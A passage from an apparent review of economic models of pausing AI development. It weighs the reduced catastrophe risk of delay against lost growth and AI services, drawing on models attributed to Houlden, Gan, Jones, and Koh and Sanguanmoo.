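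The baseline growth rate matters more for longer pauses. If risk falls by 10% a year during a pause, a 13-year pause would reduce it from 1% to 0.27%. Incomes would rise by 29% in that time at 2% growth, but by only 14% at 1%. Houlden's original results favoured long pauses only in some cases with low curvature. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had caused the original analysis to miss the best answer, and that correcting it makes pausing the best choice in more cases.

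Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, leaves out long-run growth. The model covers the 18 months in which AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and researching safety. Gan takes the risk of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which the chance is 75% if development goes at full speed.

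In one plan that Gan examines, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path at most a year late. Its computing power keeps growing during the delay, so it can follow that path with a smaller share and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8% even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to keep monthly risk below its limit. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

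Gan doesn't convert the lost services and the lower risk into a common unit, but Jones's model gives a rough idea of the scale. If AI would raise growth to 10%, a one-year delay lowers the value of the future by about 0.7% with log utility and a 2% baseline, or 0.8% with a 1% baseline. With γ at 2, the loss is about 0.2% for either baseline. These differences are negligible next to a fall in risk from 75% to 8%. The important quantity is how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it.

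Waiting can also be useful because people learn more about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is harmful and supervises a company that may know more. They show that the best guaranteed result comes from limiting how fast the company can expand the technology and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. They set the benefit of having none of the technology to zero and discount later benefits, so their model has no baseline growth rate. Leaving it out is reasonable for a delay of a year or two, when the choice between 1% and 2% growth changes incomes by no more than about 2%, but after 30 years that choice would change them by about a third.
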